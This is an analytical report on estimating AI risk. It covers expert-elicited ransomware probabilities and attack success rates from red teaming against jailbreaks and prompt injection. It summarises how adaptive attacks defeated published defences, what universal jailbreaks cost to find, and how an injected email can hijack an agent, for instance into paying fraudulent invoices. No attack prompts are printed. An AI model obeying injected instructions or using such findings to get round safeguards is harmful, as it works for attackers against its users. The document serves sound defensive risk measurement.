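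Suppose an expert gives 20 points to negligible harm, 40 to minor, 30 to substantial, 8 to severe and 2 to catastrophic. A matrix would record only one of these levels, perhaps "minor" because it is the most likely. The survey also records the 10% chance of severe or worse harm. A second risk could have the same most likely level but a 15% chance of catastrophe, and the survey results would show that difference.

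The levels are still very wide. "Severe" ranges from mass casualties up to a million deaths, and from $100 million to $10 billion in direct financial loss. "Catastrophic" financial losses start at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither definition. The published chart also shows only the average across experts. It would show 10% for catastrophe whether every expert gave it 10 points or half gave it 20 and the rest gave it none.

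### Are the numbers worth having?

The EU's Code of Practice doesn't require numerical estimates, but people can add them up and compare them with the cost of a remedy. In the ransomware example, if better backups halved the chance that encryption succeeds, from 80% to 40%, the expected loss would fall by about $51 million a year if nothing else changed. Halving the probability of any other step would save the same amount, so defenders should start with whichever is cheapest to halve.

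People can also check numbers and correct them. Murray and colleagues compared their ransomware estimates with real payments. Scaled up to all such attackers, the estimates imply about $600 million a year in ransoms, fairly close to the $813 million victims paid worldwide in 2024. But their estimates of 200 attempts per gang and a 6.4% chance of success give only about 13 successful attacks. The historical figures they cite suggest three or four per person, or about 35 for a gang of ten, which would raise the ransom total to about $1.7 billion, twice the real figure. At least one of the estimates must be wrong, and critics can look for it because the whole calculation is public.

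This comparison tests the estimates without AI, but not the predicted effect of AI. To test that effect, Murray and colleagues suggest reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but the recorded damage doesn't change. A smaller effect would be hard to detect. In one survey they use, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025, so other changes could hide a doubling caused by AI.

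Averaging experts' estimates reduces only the errors they don't share. If nine people each typically miss by 30 percentage points, their average typically misses by 10 when their errors are unrelated, but still by 30 when they all miss in the same direction for the same reason. The nine ransomware experts all started from the same estimates for the case without AI, which could have introduced a shared error. Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot than a mistaken belief that the whole field shares.

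Numerical estimates are most useful where there is regular feedback. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The participants favoured tiers based on the probability and size of harm where these can be estimated. Cybersecurity seemed a good candidate, because organisations already report many attacks and AI will probably cause minor damage before it causes major damage. Caputo and colleagues recommend using representative scenarios where the margins of error are too large, and capability tiers where even scenarios are impossible. They find the severity of losing control of an AI especially hard to estimate, because the possible outcomes vary so much.

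### What the experts assume about attackers

An elicited probability accounts for an attacker's reactions only if the question includes them or the experts think of them. Some of the nine experts did consider how gangs would behave, such as whether they would limit their attacks to avoid attention. But the ransomware model does not link the number of gangs to their chance of success, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. If AI doubled that chance, the expected loss would rise from $102 million to about $205 million. If five more gangs also joined in because of the better odds, it would rise to about $307 million. Murray and colleagues also leave out new defences that companies might adopt, partly because they expect attackers to take up AI faster than defenders.

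Better backups could therefore save much less than $51 million. Murray and colleagues cite a security company's finding that criminals turned to stealing data as organisations got better at recovering their encrypted files. This scenario covers only attacks that both steal and encrypt data, so it excludes a gang that switches to theft alone. The estimated loss would fall even if that gang kept extorting money from the same firms. Gangs could also move from small firms to large ones. Murray and colleagues model attacks on small and large firms as separate scenarios, so a change in one does not affect the other.

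An organiser can ask about such reactions directly: "If most small firms keep offline backups, how many gangs will attack large firms instead?" Repeating the question for each possible defence gives the probabilities that adversarial risk analysis requires, but comparing three defences could mean that each expert makes 150 estimates instead of 50. The experts would still be forecasting what adversaries will choose, which they have often done poorly, and they can't account for a weakness that only the attackers have found.

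When an AI agent is itself the source of harm, there is no earlier period without AI to use as a baseline. Wisakanto and colleagues add that such a system may fail in ways its designers never anticipated, so its failure rate can't be calculated from the failure rates of its parts.

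## Measuring attack success by red teaming

Experts sometimes estimate how often an attack succeeds when testers could measure it. In red teaming, people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the attack success rate is the share of their attempts that succeed. This rate can replace a guess about vulnerability, but only for attackers like the testers, with the same effort and access, and only for the system as it was on the day of the test. It doesn't show how many people will attack.

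Most published figures for AI cover two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker.

AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, warns that with millions of interactions a day, success rates like those it measured would produce a steady stream of harmful outputs. The number of harmful outputs depends on how many of the interactions are attacks, which a red team can't determine. With ten million interactions a day and a 1% success rate, there would be 100,000 successful attacks a day if every interaction were an attack, but only ten if one in 10,000 were.

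### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred. Two developers whose systems are equally resistant to attack could therefore publish rates of 1% and 63%, because one measured a single attempt and the other measured a hundred.

Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than this. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure adds one percentage point, so that the tenth attempt has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 43%.

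Repeated attempts can also achieve less than the formula predicts, because some targets are harder than others. If 5% of attempts succeed against one target in five and none succeed against the rest, the average success rate is still 1%, but a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen target have only about a 20% chance of at least one success.

Anthropic publishes attack success rates by number of attempts in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table compares some of its prompt-injection results with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's September 2026 card.

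| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Practically 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The formula overestimates attack success in every row, probably because nearly every attack fails in some scenarios. Attack success also depends on the setting. The Opus 4.6 figures are for an agent that operates ordinary software through its on-screen interface, without extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed.

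Real attackers may not get 200 attempts. Anthropic notes that attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. If each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of getting caught, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds before being caught only about 17% of the time, however many times they are willing to try. But an attacker can spread the attempts over many victims. As Anthropic notes, one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that follows its instructions.

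### Attackers who study the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences' developers had mostly tested them against fixed sets of known attacks or automated attacks not designed for the specific defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which a person or program revises after seeing how the system responds. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

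For two defences that emphasise the user's own instructions, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones. For a defence that trains the model on known attacks, it rose from 2% to 96%. Another defence relies on a check that attackers aren't supposed to know about. Adaptive attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know about the check and 95% of the time when they did.

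The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On selected scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the humans because there were hundreds of them, but it shows that a defence that withstands a good automated attack can still fail against people.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so these percentages don't forecast how often real attacks succeed. The team accepts that the filters it defeated can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

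AI4I found a similar contrast in frontier models. Fixed attacks succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, usually after only one or two revisions. The large number of attempts makes the 0.2% figure precise, but it applies only to attackers who never revise their attacks.

The low figures for Fable 5.1 in the table above also come from fixed attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition to hijack AI agents, run by Gray Swan with government institutes and AI developers. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and no model was immune. Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks in its competitions that worked on several models. Models that the competitors had targeted tend to do worse on it, because the attacks suit them, so Anthropic reports results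 only for models that were not targets. This makes comparisons fairer, but it also means that Fable 5.1 faced attacks designed for other models.

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which it trains on earlier Claude models. It has built a stronger version with longer training and more varied attacks. Anthropic reports how both did in the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each and without the company's extra checks for injected instructions:

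| Model | Earlier version: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Stronger version: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier version of the attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. A buyer who saw only one of these tests could choose the wrong model. Anthropic considers the stronger version a stress test rather than a realistic threat, partly because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios used in the test.

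The extra checks cut the stronger version's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but it still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38. The checks therefore help much more against an attacker with one attempt than against one with 200.

The rates also describe a whole system, not only the model they are reported for. When a filter suspects that a request involves hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. Every successful attack by the stronger version came through Opus 4.8. Anthropic could therefore change the success rate considerably by adjusting the filter or replacing Opus 4.8, without altering Fable 5.1.

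### Hours and dollars to the first success

A success rate per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt, which could be an automated message or an afternoon of expert work. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring the time or money an attacker spends before the first success. If attempts cost $2 each and succeed 1% of the time, the first success costs $200 on average. An analyst can use this average directly as the cost of a step in an attack tree.

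UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak in each, one that works for a wide range of malicious requests, and tested it on biological misuse. This took them 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known weakness was enough, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

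A single search gives only a rough estimate of the average time to success. If successes arrive at a constant rate, one success after seven hours gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 280 hours for that average. Search times for two equally strong systems would differ at least fortyfold by luck only about one time in 20, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

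Protection is also uneven within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a red-teamer describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that reported only the five hours would overstate the model's overall security.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how many dollars it takes to jailbreak a model. FAR.AI built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry or hacking. For Grok 4.5, finding a universal jailbreak that worked in every area cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost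 less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for an attacker who has the toolkit but makes little further effort. For some models, an expert who built on what worked found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The price of the first success is also a poor guide to the price of the second, because someone who copies a published method avoids most of the work of discovering it, as with the attacks on car components that Breier and Hou scored.

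### What a clean test rules out

The limit that testers can set on an agent's failure rate after runs without a failure has a counterpart for attacks. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 1%. At that rate, an attacker with a hundred attempts would probably succeed at least once, so a test of this size in which no attack succeeds is weak evidence that a system can withstand a persistent attacker.

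The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 attempts are ten versions of each of 30 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent observations. The upper limit is then about 9.5%.

More failed attempts lower the limit on the success rate only for the same kind of attacker. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a test in which 6,000 attempts failed. By the same calculation, the success rate for attempts like those is probably below 0.05%. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers have made such attacks much harder. He still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

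Tests of GPT-5.6 show how much the kind of attacker matters. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported before releasing the model, so the two teams did not test identical systems. AISI still expected more red teaming to find similar attacks.

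A test may also find no successful attacks because of which requests reached the model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests during the test with the stronger version of Shade, and none led to a successful attack. The formula would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.1%. But the filter had sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, presumably including those that looked most like hacking, so the 0.1% can't be used to predict how Fable 5.1 would do without the filter.

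### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test with a thousand prompts may miss a failure that appears when people send a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful answer, even if the answers seen so far were harmless. For example, a prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. If n prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

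1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A few prompts can account for most of this risk. If ten prompts in 100,000 each have a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer and the rest have none, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 40%. A test of 100 randomly chosen prompts would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

The researchers found that the exponent of the most dangerous prompt's probability tends to shrink by a steady fraction with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−5. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, it will be about 4.2 for 10,000 prompts and 3.5 for 100,000, which gives a forecast probability of about one in 3,000 for the worst prompt in 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the pattern to the ten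 highest probabilities in the test.

They tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which misses other wordings of the same information.

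A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast of one in 3,000 is more useful than a report that no failures occurred. But the method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who don't adapt, and leave open how well the forecasts hold when attackers change their prompts in response to the model. The method suits a developer who expects similar traffic, but it can't replace adaptive red teaming.

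### Combining success rates with numbers of attackers

To turn a success rate into a risk estimate, an analyst also needs the number of attackers and the damage each success would cause. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices, and criminal groups try to hijack it with prompt injections. The red team finds that at least one of ten fixed attacks succeeds in 1% of trials, and at least one of ten adaptive attempts succeeds in 20%. The red-teamers judge that real criminals fall between the two and would get about ten attempts before the company noticed, so each group's chance of success is 1–20%.

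The red team has no special knowledge of how many groups will attempt a hijacking, so the company's analyst consults fraud reports, records of blocked attempts and outside experts, and estimates 5–50 groups a year. Half of all hijackings lead to a payment, and the average payment is £40,000, so the average hijacking costs £20,000.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 5 | 16 | 50 |
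| Chance that a group hijacks the agent | 1% | 4.5% | 20% |
| Expected loss per year | £1,000 | £14,400 | £200,000 |

Both extremes are unlikely. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, and each range is the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, the 90% interval for the expected loss is about £2,100 to £94,000. A safeguard that costs £150,000 a year would then be hard to justify, while one that costs £1,500 and stops most attacks would probably be worth buying.

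More red teaming would only partly narrow this range. Even if the company knew the chance of a hijacking was exactly 4.5%, the expected loss would still be anywhere from £4,500 to £45,000, because the number of groups would be as uncertain as before. The company would learn more from better fraud data.

The groups, like copies of one AI model, may not be independent. If one group sells a working attack to the others, most of them could succeed in the same month.

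Adaptive red teaming accounts for attackers who respond to a defence by changing their technique, but it doesn't show whether they will choose a different target. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the chance of a hijacking from 4.5% to 1%. If 16 groups still try, the expected loss falls from £14,400 to £3,200. If some of them start sending false invoices to the company's human staff instead, the loss from hijackings falls further, but the company's total loss may not fall any further.

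FAR.AI makes a similar point about AI developers, since an attacker who is refused by one model will probably try others. Suppose an attacker tries four models once each, with a 1% chance of success on two of them and 50% on the other two. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 75.5%. If the developers of the two stronger models cut their rates to 0.1%, both could truthfully report a tenfold improvement, but the attacker's overall chance of success would fall only to about 75.0%.

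### Effort, age and selective reporting

Red teams often spend less effort than the attackers they stand in for. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1. It failed to get a complete working attack on any of its test tasks from Fable 5.1 alone, but succeeded in four sessions by also using a less capable model. If 1,000 people each attacked the model for an hour after its release, they would spend more than 13 times as many hours as Trajectory Labs did. Developers can add automated testing, and Forkast reports that OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. But GPU hours can't be converted into expert hours, because a program may repeat the same kinds of attack for weeks.

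Results also become outdated when the defence changes. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the models. Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, so any success rate measured with that technique before the change became far too high. The 99% figure doesn't apply to other techniques. New models also replace old ones quickly. The figures for Fable 5.1 date from 1 September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that model's successor ten weeks later.

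Even a model's settings can change how often attacks succeed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that researchers at Cisco, a networking company, successfully attacked Grok 4.1 Fast in 88.3% of extended conversations, but in only 43.5% with its reasoning mode on. They found no public benchmark or developer's report showing this difference. A company that relies on a published attack success rate should check that it uses the model with the same settings.

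Testers and developers may also disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs came from another source and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. UK AISI cautions that its measure of success doesn't show whether a model's answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. An analyst who counts every answer that gets past the safeguards as a completed attack will overestimate the risk.

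Developers choose which results to publish. VentureBeat compared the prompt-injection results of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how success grew with the number of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This refusal rate doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. If the remaining 8.5% are random lapses, an attacker who asks ten times has a 59% chance of at least one success. If the model always answers the same 8.5% of requests and always refuses the rest, asking ten times doesn't help.
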